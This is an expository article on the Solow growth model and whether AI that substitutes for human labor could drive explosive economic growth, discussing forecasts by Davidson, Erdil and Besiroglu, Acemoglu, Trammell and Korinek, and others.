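# The Solow steady state and why AI must substitute for labor to produce explosive growth

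## The Solow model: why more machines alone cannot sustain growth

The Solow growth model is economists' standard account of how saving, population and technology determine a country's long-run income. In the model, each machine added to a given workforce raises output by less than the last one, so saving and investment cannot sustain growth by themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) that only adds to the stock of equipment faces the same limit.

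That limit is the starting point for a dispute about how much AI could speed up the world economy, which now grows about 3% a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked whether growth could exceed 30% a year this century. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), of the research group Epoch AI, concluded that growth could plausibly speed up about tenfold if AI broadly substitutes for human labor. Readers need the older Solow model to understand why their conclusion depends on AI substituting for labor.

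### Origins

Roy Harrod in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946 built growth theories in which production needs capital and labor in fixed proportions, such as one truck per driver. Saving determines how fast capital grows, and population determines how fast the workforce grows. Unless the two rates happen to match, a growing number of workers or machines sit idle. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Solow traced this "knife-edge" to the assumption of fixed proportions, which he dropped. If firms can use more machines per worker when machines are plentiful, the economy adjusts to the workforce's growth rate.

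The Australian economist Trevor Swan reached the same model independently and published it ten months later, so some textbooks call it the Solow-Swan model. Dimand and Spencer (2008), in *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*, attribute Swan's obscurity partly to accidents of timing and place of publication.

### How the model works

The usual textbook version writes output as

Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

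where K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. Technology here multiplies labor: doubling A has the same effect as doubling the workforce, so economists call AL the number of "effective workers". The exponent α lies between zero and one. In competitive markets it equals capital's share of income, roughly a third.

Doubling capital and effective labor together doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by much less. If α is one third and an economy makes 100 units of output with 100 machines, a second hundred machines adds 26 units, a third hundred adds 18 and a fourth adds 15. Capital has diminishing returns here because the workforce and its technology stay fixed as the number of machines grows.

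The remaining assumptions are simple. People save a constant fraction s of output, and all of it becomes new capital. A fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year. The workforce grows at rate n and technology at rate g, both for reasons outside the model. (Solow's original was leaner: it counted output net of depreciation and brought in technology only as an extension.)

Now let k stand for capital per effective worker. Its change over time is

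dk/dt = s·k^α − (n + g + δ)·k

The first term is investment. The second is the investment needed just to stand still, because machines wear out and there are more effective workers to equip every year. When the two are equal, k stops changing. This is the steady state, the point at which investment only just keeps capital per effective worker constant, so that further growth must come from outside capital accumulation. Solving for it gives

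k* = (s / (n + g + δ))^(1/(1−α))

When capital is very scarce, one more machine adds a lot of output, so investment exceeds what replacement requires and k rises. As k rises, each additional machine adds less output and therefore less saving, but needs as much upkeep as the first. Investment plotted against k is a curve that keeps flattening, while replacement is a straight line, so the curve must eventually cross the line and stay below it. Beyond the crossing, saving is too low to maintain the existing capital, and k falls back.

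This argument assumes that the curve flattens completely, but Solow noticed that it might not. In one of the paper's examples, machines alone can produce output. If saving is high enough in that example, the curve stays above the line and capital per worker grows without limit. The case for explosive growth from AI depends on this exception.

### What doubling the saving rate does

If α = 1/3, the saving rate is 20%, the workforce grows 1% a year, technology improves 2% a year and capital depreciates 5% a year, then n + g + δ = 0.08. Steady-state capital per effective worker is k* = (0.2/0.08)^1.5, or about 3.95, and output per effective worker is about 1.58. Total output grows at 3% a year and output per person at 2%.

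Suppose the country permanently doubles its saving rate to 40%. In the new steady state, k* is about 11.2 and output per effective worker is about 2.24. Capital per effective worker has nearly tripled, but output is only 41% higher than it would have been at the old saving rate.

Growth jumps at first. Investment had been running at 8% of the capital stock, exactly enough to stand still. It is now 16%, so capital per effective worker starts growing at 8% a year. A third of that passes into output, which adds about 2.7 percentage points and takes growth from 3% to 5.7%. Then it fades:

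| Years after saving doubles | Output growth per year | Output relative to the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% | the same |
| 10 | 4.1% | 19% higher |
| 25 | 3.4% | 32% higher |
| 50 | 3.1% | 39% higher |
| Long run | 3.0% | 41% higher |

Because people now consume only 60% of output instead of 80%, their consumption initially falls by a quarter and ends up just 6% higher in the long run. Swan also found that higher saving raises growth only temporarily, using a version of the model that included scarce land. Solow later remarked, in a passage that Dimand and Spencer quote, that Swan's model makes capital accumulation "a disconcertingly weak reed".

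In the steady state, output per person grows at g, the growth rate of technology. The saving rate affects the level of output per person but not this steady-state growth rate. The model does not explain where g comes from, since it takes technology as given.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) attributes developed countries' continued growth since the Industrial Revolution to steady improvements, of about 2% a year, in technology that makes labor more effective. Capital is an accumulable input, one whose stock rises when output rises. Human labor in rich countries no longer grows with output, so it becomes the scarce input, and inventions that make it more productive tend to be the profitable ones.

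### Why capital follows productivity

Capital accumulation still amplifies improvements that come from elsewhere. The usual measure of technology is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of capital and labor. Suppose a new tool raises TFP by 1%. Output immediately rises by 1%. With a constant saving rate, investment also rises by 1%, and in time so does the capital stock, which adds another third of a percent to output. That extra output brings more investment, which adds a ninth of a percent, and so on. In total, output rises by 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5%.

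In general the multiplier is 1/(1−α), so it depends heavily on capital's share, α. It is 1.5 when the share is a third and 2 when it is a half, and it rises without limit as the share approaches one. The full effect takes decades. With the numbers above, about half of the adjustment happens in the first 13 years. Solow described the mechanism in 1956, although an algebra error made his figure for the resulting growth of output too low.

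### AI as better equipment

AI might be a very good tool that people use at work, without changing the division between capital and labor. If such a tool raises TFP by 10% over a decade, then once capital has adjusted, output is about 15% higher than it would have been. Growth is faster during the transition and then returns to 3%. Economists call this one-time rise in output a level effect. A more useful tool would raise output more, but it would still leave the long-run growth rate unchanged. To have a growth effect, AI would have to raise g itself, year after year.

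*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. Productivity grew faster while people were installing light bulbs. The extra growth faded once everyone had them, but output per hour was permanently higher.

A level effect can still be very large. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Being twice as rich in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, which they already consider massive. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than the double-digit rates that AI insiders commonly predict.

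Two forecasts from 2024 estimated the size of the step. The first was by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and was published in a journal the following year. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimated the gain in TFP by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. The gain was at most 0.66% over ten years, or under 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to less than 0.53%, on the grounds that the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn.

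Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, replied with the same formula and different inputs, and got about 0.7 points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
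| Labor's share of value added in those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Most of the tenfold gap comes from multiplying together three moderately higher inputs. On the second row, Aghion and Bunel seem to have the stronger case. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, and keeping it fixed for a decade means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. They assumed instead that computing costs fall by 22% a year. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points, and a separate comparison with the spread of electricity and of digital technology gave 0.8 to 1.3.

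Both forecasts reflect the evidence available when they were made. The cost savings come from early studies of people working with an AI assistant, such as customer service staff whose productivity rose by 14% in the first month and later by about 25%. In these studies, AI served almost purely as equipment for workers. Aghion and Bunel said explicitly that the resulting rise in growth would be temporary and would end once the whole economy had adopted AI. They left out AI's effect on research, which they thought could raise growth permanently.

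Neither side has changed its estimates much since. In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over the decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1–1.5% higher (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). Aghion and Bunel repeated their estimate of 0.8 to 1.3 points in a later op-ed, *Ignore the doomsayers*. Other recent estimates are closer to theirs than to Acemoglu's. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, added up projections for 65 US industries and found a gain of at most 0.9 points a year.

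In June, Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that for really huge gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly the whole range of human cognitive work. Researchers who expect explosive growth would mostly agree with Acemoglu on this. They disagree about how close such systems are, and therefore about whether a formula for better tools is the right one to use.

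### Two meanings of "explosive"

"Explosive growth" has two meanings. Davidson and later writers at Epoch AI use it for growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. Others use it for growth whose rate keeps rising. Davidson calls this super-exponential growth, but "accelerating growth" is a clearer name.

Explosive growth and accelerating growth can each occur without the other. An economy that grew at a steady 35% a year would be growing explosively, but its growth would not be accelerating. According to Davidson's figures, world growth has accelerated over the past ten thousand years but has never come near 30% a year. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and a few hundred more to reach 3%.

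Some authors use a stronger version of the second meaning. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use "explodes" to mean that income in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth can accelerate without this happening. If the growth rate rises by one percentage point every year, for example, output is still finite at every date. But if the growth rate doubles each time output doubles, an economy that starts with 3% growth reaches infinite output on paper in about 33 years. A real economy cannot produce infinite output, so some limit missing from the equations would have to slow growth before then.

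Saving more would not produce either kind of explosion in the Solow economy above. Even if people saved all their output, growth would start at about 13.7% and then decline.

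## What changes when machines can do the work of labor

In the Solow economy, investment runs into diminishing returns because the workforce does not grow when output does. Suppose instead that machines can do everything workers do. Output is then

Y = AK + BL

where K is capital and L is human labor, as before. A is now the yearly output of one unit of capital working alone, and B is the output of one worker. Economists call this case perfect substitution. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

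The thousandth machine now adds as much output as the first. With a saving rate s and depreciation δ, capital grows each year at the rate

sA + sBL/K − δ

As machines accumulate, the middle term, the contribution of human workers, shrinks toward zero. If sA is larger than δ, growth settles at sA − δ and the economy never reaches a steady state. A higher saving rate then raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in the Solow economy it raises only the level of output.

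Permanent growth can still be slow. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the US capital stock in 2019 at about $70 trillion and GDP at $20 trillion, or 29 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital. If machines working alone matched that ratio, then with 20% saving and 5% depreciation the economy would grow at 0.7% a year, which is slower than today. At the same saving rate, 30% growth would require $1.75 of output per dollar of capital, six times as much. Even if people saved everything, growth at the current ratio would be only 24%.

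Growth would accelerate if machines kept improving, because the growth rate rises with A. Inventors have good reason to improve machines once labor is no longer the scarce input. But accelerating growth may take a long time to become explosive. If A rose by 2% a year from today's 29 cents, it would take about 90 years for growth to reach 30%, or 19 years if A rose by 10% a year.

### How easily machines must replace workers

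Most machines are neither perfect substitutes for workers nor useless without them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where they fall in between. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. The standard formula with a constant elasticity (CES) is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here a is the weight on capital. The elasticity is zero for fixed proportions, one for the textbook Solow formula, and infinite for perfect substitution. Capital and labor are gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one and gross complements when it is below one.

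Dividing by K gives output per unit of capital:

Y/K = [a + (1−a)(BL/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As capital becomes abundant, the ratio of output to capital falls. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one or less, the ratio falls to zero and the economy reaches the Solow steady state. If the elasticity is above one, the ratio falls only to a floor of a^(1/ρ). Accumulation can then sustain growth if the saving rate times this floor exceeds depreciation plus the growth rate of the effective workforce.

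That condition is hard to meet. The example economy in the previous section saved 20% of its output and needed investment of 8% of its capital stock to keep capital per effective worker constant, so its floor would have to be above 0.4. Suppose a is one third, with units chosen so that one unit of capital and one effective worker together make one unit of output. An elasticity of 1.25 then gives a floor of 0.004, and an elasticity of 2 gives 0.11. Even perfect substitution gives only 0.33. So besides being able to replace workers, machines must produce enough, relative to what they cost, for the savings from their output to cover replacing them and adding more.

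The exception that Solow noticed in 1956 is a case of this kind. Its formula, Y = (a√K + √L)², has an elasticity of 2 and a floor of a². Since output here is net of depreciation, the condition is that s·a² exceeds the growth rate of the workforce, n, and no technical progress is needed. In Solow's formulas for this example, the wage is 1 + a√(K/L), so it keeps rising as machines accumulate, while labor's share of income is one divided by the wage. When the wage reaches 10, workers receive a tenth of output. Under perfect substitution they would do worse, because the wage would stay at B however many machines there were.

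Machines might cross this line without any breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which people can build robot workers at a fixed cost but at first have no reason to, because human labor is cheaper. Wages rise as ordinary equipment accumulates and technology improves. In their model, robots become worth building when capital per worker exceeds the price of a robot times α/(1−α), where α is capital's share. The United States has about $390,000 of capital per worker. With α at 0.3, a robot that replaced one worker, lasted as long as other capital and cost nothing to run would be worth building at any price below about $900,000, though explosive growth requires a much lower price.

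### The price of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how much lower. In their model output is proportional to L^0.7 K^0.3, and L counts human and AI workers alike. People save a fraction s of output and spend it on ordinary capital and on AI workers, which cost c dollars each. Both inputs are therefore accumulable. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers, matching labor's exponent. If technology stands still and almost nothing wears out, then

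growth ≈ 1262 · s / c^0.7

The constant comes from US output, capital and employment in 2019. Setting growth at 30% and solving for the price gives

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The derivation in the appendix is correct, and recalculating it from the same data gives the same constant. It uses 180 million workers, but the main text lists 165 million. Using the main text's figure would make the constant about $164,000. With a saving rate of 20%, the limit on c is $15,000.

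Their estimate of what an AI worker cost in 2023 was also $15,000. They assumed that the software was as efficient as the brain, which their best guess put at 10^15 operations per second, and that it ran on Nvidia's H100 chip. At that cost, an ordinary Western saving rate would have been just enough for explosive growth, even with no further progress in technology.

However, the $15,000 seems to cover only about one year of work. The estimate has a $30,000 chip running for three years at 40% of its top speed and using another $30,000 of electricity. One brain's worth of computing takes about 0.6 of a chip, or $37,500 over the three years. The growth formula should use this larger figure, since c is the price of a worker that the economy buys and keeps. It should also include depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that depreciation of 30% a year would double the required saving rate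 to 40%. The table shows what their model implies at 20% saving, with and without depreciation. The last column assumes that AI workers last three years and that other capital depreciates by 5% a year.

| Price of an AI worker | Growth if nothing wears out | Growth with wear |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | below zero |
| $37,500 | 16% | below zero |
| $15,000 | 30% | 9% |
| $6,700 | 53% | 30% |
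| $1,500 | 151% | 127% |

"Below zero" means that AI workers and capital would not produce enough to replace themselves as they wear out, so the human workforce would still limit output. On these numbers, AI workers at 2023 prices would not have sustained growth by themselves, but the price is falling. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about 2.5 years for computing hardware. If that has continued, the $37,500 worker of 2023 costs about $15,000 at the end of 2026 and will cost $6,700 around the end of 2029. With the corrected estimate, their conclusion therefore still holds, but several years later.

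The brain estimate matters more. A tenfold increase in c cuts growth by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five. Erdil and Besiroglu's upper estimate of 10^16 operations per second lowers growth in their formula from 30% to 6%, and they agree that explosive growth would then have been unlikely at 2023 prices. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) used an even higher estimate of 10^18. But there is no reason to think that the brain is the most efficient design possible, and software that needed a tenth of the computing would raise growth about fivefold.

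Robot bodies would add to the cost of AI workers. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote. If every AI worker needed one, c would rise from $15,000 to $115,000, and growth would fall to about 7% even if nothing wore out. They expect robots to get cheaper as production expands but don't estimate by how much. Building also takes time. In their appendix, investment that responds with a lag of about three years reduces growth from 30% to 19%. They reasonably consider this effect small next to the other uncertainties, but 19% is below their threshold for explosive growth.

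Another objection is that more workers may not make each person much richer. When population doubles, output can double because twice as many people are consuming the same things. AI workers do not consume, so their output would have to raise the living standards of the people already here, who at some point may want better goods more than additional ones. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this, but reply that raising everyone to the standard of the richest residents of their own country would multiply GDP many times over, using only goods that already exist. Their argument seems right for the first few doublings of GDP and gets weaker after that.

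Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run only about 10 million AI workers. That stock has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, within about three and a half years it could run as many AI workers as there are human workers in the United States.

### Who saves enough to buy the machines

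All these calculations hold the saving rate constant, but replacing workers changes who earns the income and therefore how much of it people save. Trammell and Korinek report evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital, so automation could raise saving. They also cite models in which saving could fall because retirees own most of the capital and spend it. They show that, under the usual assumptions about how people trade off present and future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to keep growth from accelerating when machines keep improving.

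The transition could still run short of funds, because workers' savings help pay for the machines that replace them. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out that automation reduces this funding if it cuts wages too quickly. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which saving out of the income from capital and artificial labor is enough to maintain the machines and continue automating without workers' savings.

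The economy moves toward that point when output rises or when the owners of machines receive a larger share of it. The larger share can be enough on its own. In their model, further automation can strengthen breakaway even if it slightly reduces output, because it moves income to people whose saving finances more machines. Adding artificial workers always increases this source of saving. It lowers workers' total income if artificial and human labor are close substitutes and raises it if they are not. The result is theoretical, with no estimate of when breakaway would occur, but it makes the assumption of a constant saving rate s in the growth formulas seem less safe during the transition than after it.

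### Land and other fixed inputs

Solow explicitly assumed that the economy has no scarce resource like land. Trammell and Korinek put one back in. Machines can now replace workers, but production also needs an input that nobody can make more of. The Solow steady state then returns, with land in the place that labor used to occupy. With a constant population, long-run growth is

growth = g_A / (1 − capital's share)

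where g_A is the growth rate of total factor productivity. This is the multiplier from the Solow model, but capital's share is now much larger because it includes the work that machines have taken over. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income today. If land's share is 5%, full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%, and the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 20. Productivity growth of 1% a year would eventually produce output growth of 20%.

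Growth could take a very long time to speed up. With 20% saving, 5% depreciation and today's 29 cents of output per dollar of capital, an economy would start out growing at 1.7% and take nearly a century to reach 8%. If cheap AI workers instead raised output to $1.75 per dollar of capital at the outset, growth would start near 30% and drift down toward 20%. So for the next few decades, the price of machine labor matters far more than the scarcity of land.

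The 5% share might not stay constant. If land or energy is a gross complement to everything else, its share of income rises as machines multiply, and it eventually stops growth. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and buildings cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that, even without any gain in efficiency, output could grow about a hundredfold before it hit these limits, which would take less than 18 years at 30% a year. They judge it "unlikely", which they define as a 10–33% chance, that fixed or slow-growing inputs would prevent explosive growth. Energy and land look sufficient for that much growth, but the calculation does not show that people could build power stations and factories quickly enough to use them.

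### How well machines substitute for labor today

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are below one. A meta-analysis of US studies by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, which Erdil and Besiroglu cite, found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. Nordhaus reviewed earlier studies and could not reliably distinguish the elasticity from one. On either reading, capital accumulation cannot yet sustain growth.

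These numbers describe past machines, most of which needed an operator, so they give little guidance about AI that can do a whole job. *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), gives three reasons why measuring AI directly is also difficult. A few frontier companies do most of the investing, so an estimated elasticity may mainly reflect those companies. Many other firms rent AI through cloud services, which official statistics often do not count as capital. Firms also have to reorganize before they can replace workers on a large scale, so early data understate the eventual response.

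Another approach is to look for the side effects of substitution. In a 2021 journal article, Nordhaus first simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year. Growth rose slowly for decades, then shot up after about 70 years. Nordhaus then looked for seven signs of this pattern in US data up to about 2015. Five were absent or ambiguous. The other two were present, but at their pace, growth of 20% a year was still about a century away or more. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a successor to these tests, and the table compares its July 2026 results with Nordhaus's.

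| Sign | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to measure promptly |
| Rising productivity growth | No | No break from recent levels |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Accelerating ratio of capital to output | No | Dropped: could move either way |
| Rising share of information capital | Yes, slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
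| Productivity gains that official statistics miss | No | Dropped: hard to measure |
| Spending shifts toward fast-improving goods | No | Not included |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 indicators. Two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral, and the researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Output, productivity and total energy use are growing at about their usual rates. The two strong readings largely reflect old trends. The researchers compare current data with a trend they hold flat after 2010, so a share that keeps rising as it did before counts as evidence. Nordhaus also warned that mismeasurement and housing may account for much of the rise in capital's share.

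Nordhaus's century-long forecasts deserve little weight because they extend recent trends. For example, capital's share had risen by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100. But if explosive growth depends on the price of an AI worker falling below some threshold, these trends could look ordinary until shortly before the price reached it.

One of the newer indicators, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, measures the replacement of labor by machines more directly. It measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital and how much goes to workers, across the whole supply chain. A capital share of 100% would mean that machines made the product and all its inputs without human labor. In electronics, the industry that would have to build the AI workers, this share is flat or slightly falling.

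## The loop through research: Davidson's argument and its later tests

The growth rates in the previous section take technology as given. If AI workers can also do research, output can be invested in better technology as well as in more workers and machines, and better technology raises output again. Davidson based the case for explosive growth on this loop and argued that a similar one ran for most of human history.

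### Ideas and increasing returns

The argument starts from the fact that ideas are "non-rival", meaning that every factory can use the same design at once, while only one factory at a time can use a given machine. If a country builds a copy of every factory and finds a second set of workers to run the copies, output doubles without any new ideas. If total factor productivity also doubles, output quadruples. Production therefore has increasing returns to capital, labor and technology taken together.

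Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if people can use output to get more of these inputs. In Davidson's account, they could do this before about 1880, because more output meant more food and so more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again.

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a model of this kind to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. Its median date for the first year of explosive growth was 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. But the model's estimate of growth in 2020 was about 7%, roughly twice the true rate. Davidson built a variant that starts from recent growth. Its median was 2082, with a range of 2035 to 2870, which is too wide to be of much use for setting dates.

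Michael Kremer's 1993 study compared five regions that had no contact with one another for about 10,000 years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their initial populations. Chance alone would produce that match one time in 120, but the regions also differed in many ways other than population.

Nobody has good data on output before 1500, but Davidson argues that this hardly affects the forecasts. When Roodman moved every data point to the top or bottom of its range of uncertainty, the median date shifted by less than five years. This supports the forecast more than it supports the loop as an explanation of past growth, because Davidson concedes that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE. In that case, the loop had no visible effect on growth for most of recorded history.

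Most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman's own results partly support this view, since growth sped up more in that period than his fitted model can easily explain. Davidson replies that anyone who believes in a one-time change still has to explain why there cannot be another. That seems right as a reply to people who rule out explosive growth, but it gives no reason to expect it.

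### Why growth stopped accelerating

From about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output now raised incomes but not the population, so labor was no longer an accumulable input. Capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns, and output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year since.

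Another possible reason growth stopped accelerating is that ideas became harder to find. A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which most of this literature relies on, implies that each time US productivity doubles, the next 1% of growth takes almost nine times as much research effort. If this is why the acceleration ended, AI workers might not bring it back.

Davidson tested this explanation in several growth models. Growth still accelerates in them if population rises with output, even when research returns are as poor as Bloom estimated. If population doesn't rise with output, growth stops accelerating, even when ideas get harder to find much more slowly than Bloom estimated. If the models describe research correctly, this suggests that the demographic transition did more to end the acceleration than ideas getting harder to find.

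These are mostly semi-endogenous growth models, in which research produces technology but ideas get harder to find, so lasting growth requires ever more researchers. Davidson gives them about a 75% chance of explaining the past century. They also imply that growth will slow as population growth slows, which Davidson considers the most likely outcome if advanced AI does not arrive.

The last premise is that AI workers would restore the broken link. Society could use its output to buy more of them, they would produce more ideas, and growth would accelerate as it did before 1880. Skeptics point out that machines have been taking over work, including research, for more than a century while the growth rate has stayed the same. Davidson answers that the tasks left to humans held growth back each time, and that AI able to do every task would leave none to humans.

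### The odds, and a skeptical reviewer

In the main text of his report, Davidson puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it then causes explosive growth at more than one third. The overall chance of explosive growth is therefore more than 10%. In the outline of the appendices, he puts it at about 30% by 2100. The two figures are compatible because the 10% is a lower bound and the 30% is a best guess. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the 30% as if it assumed that the AI had already arrived, but Davidson gives it as the overall probability. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50%.

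The chance of getting the AI is the part of this estimate that has become most outdated since 2021. For someone who is now sure that such AI will arrive this century, the estimate reduces to the other factor, which is more than one third.

Economists have generally been far more doubtful. In the survey Davidson discusses, every expert was 90% confident that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Davidson notes that the experts rated their own expertise at six out of ten on average, and that the survey showed them growth data only for the twentieth century.

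The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, thought 30% growth very unlikely. Part of the case for it is that the growth rate has already risen tenfold twice. Jones objected that these ratios depend on how close to zero the early rates were, which nobody knows. History clearly shows an increase of about three percentage points. Davidson partly answers this in the report by arguing that the same caution in 1750 would have led people to rule out 3% growth. But that shows only that unprecedented growth is possible, so Jones seems right that the ratios are weak evidence for 30%.

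Jones also pointed out that 25 years of 30% growth a year would make people about 700 times richer, whereas Americans today are only about 100 times richer than people on the edge of starvation. People would have to replace most of their infrastructure repeatedly, despite resistance from those who own it or work with it. Research would have to wait for experiments, some of which need equipment on the scale of a particle collider. Jones found a burst of perhaps a decade more plausible, though even that would raise output about 14-fold.

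### How strong the loop must be

Erdil and Besiroglu reduce the loop to two equations:

Y = A·K^β

(1/A)·dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

Here K is everything that output can buy for use in production, including AI workers, and β measures its returns. A is total factor productivity and I is investment in research. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much faster technology advances when research investment rises, and it is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. Growth accelerates if

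λ/φ + β > 1

To see why, suppose output rises by 1% and people invest the same share of it as before. Capital eventually rises by 1%, which adds β percent to output. Research investment also rises by 1%, which eventually raises technology by λ/φ percent. If β + λ/φ is greater than 1, each round of growth sets off a larger one.

Bloom's estimate for the US economy is λ/φ = 0.32. If AI can replace all labor, copying every machine and AI worker doubles output, so β is 1 and the sum is 1.32. The condition holds for any β above 0.68. The share of income going to land and other fixed inputs could therefore be almost a third, far more than it is now, without stopping the acceleration.

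The condition does not determine when explosive growth would begin. Suppose the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.3, so that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about a quarter. Growth then takes 100 years to rise from 3% to 30%, but only about 22 years to rise from 10% to 30%. If β is 1 and λ is at most 1, the equations give a long-run power of no more than 0.24, which makes both periods at least a quarter longer. Most of the time passes while growth is still slow, so the timing depends mostly on how much cheap AI workers raise growth at the start.

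### Automating research alone

AI might learn to do research long before it can do most other work. Trammell and Korinek considered an economy in which machines do all the research but production still needs people. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machine researchers, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With a constant population, growth eventually fades.

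The condition above gives the same result. Capital's exponent in production stays at about a third, so the sum is 0.32 + 0.33 = 0.65, well short of one. If the population keeps growing, automating research raises long-run growth, but not by much. In Trammell and Korinek's calculation, population growth of 1% a year would support technology growth of 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

An acceleration that fades slowly can still begin with a large burst. Trammell and Korinek estimate that existing chips could run 10 million AI workers, which would roughly match the number of human researchers in the world. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US GDP, so there is room to buy much more. Such a burst could also hasten the development of machines that replace workers in the rest of the economy, in which case the acceleration would last.

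The economy-wide estimate of 0.32 may be too low for AI. The average ability of human researchers has probably fallen as their numbers grew, whereas companies can run many copies of their best model. A study that Trammell and Korinek cite corrects for the fall in ability and estimates 0.6, which raises the sum to 0.93, still just short of the threshold. AI researchers may also gain more from scale than people do, because one large system can combine ideas that would otherwise be spread across different people.

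Returns to research are much higher in chips and AI software, the two fields that determine how many AI workers can be run on a given budget. The efficiency of chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves them, so λ/φ is around 5 if the industry borrowed nothing from other fields. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek infer a value above 1. If progress in chips and software could drive the whole economy, automating research might be enough to produce explosive growth.

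They also describe forces that would weaken the loop. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, however many researchers are available. Useful research may need data that only ordinary economic activity generates. And companies may stop investing in innovations if the next one arrives before they have recovered their costs. Trammell and Korinek consider automating production the more reliable route to fast growth because it doesn't depend on how strong these forces are.

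### Feedback between fields

The chip and software estimates matter more once research in one field helps the others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026, NBER Working Paper 35155) gives a general condition for explosive growth in this case, using "explosive" to mean accelerating. In the technological loop, advances in one field of research help the others. In the economic loop, research raises output, which pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

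A simplified version shows what each part contributes. The amount of AI labor depends on how many chips people buy, how good the chips are and how efficient the software is. Let AI do a share f of the work, and assume an elasticity of substitution of one between its tasks and those of humans. Now increase AI labor by 1%:

- Hardware research effort rises by f percent. With returns of 5, chips become 5f percent better.
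- Software research effort also rises by f percent. With returns of 1, software becomes f percent more efficient.
- Research in the rest of the economy raises productivity by 0.32f percent. After capital has adjusted, output is 0.48f percent higher.
- AI labor in production adds another f percent to output, again after capital has adjusted.

Each of these adds more AI labor, because better chips and software make that labor cheaper and higher output pays for more chips. If these additions total more than the original 1%, growth accelerates. The table gives the share of work that AI would have to do for this to happen, with hardware returns of 5 and of 2.5.

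| Where AI does the work | Total effect of 1% more AI labor | Share needed | Share needed if hardware returns are 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% | 40% |
| Hardware and software research | 6f | 17% | 29% |
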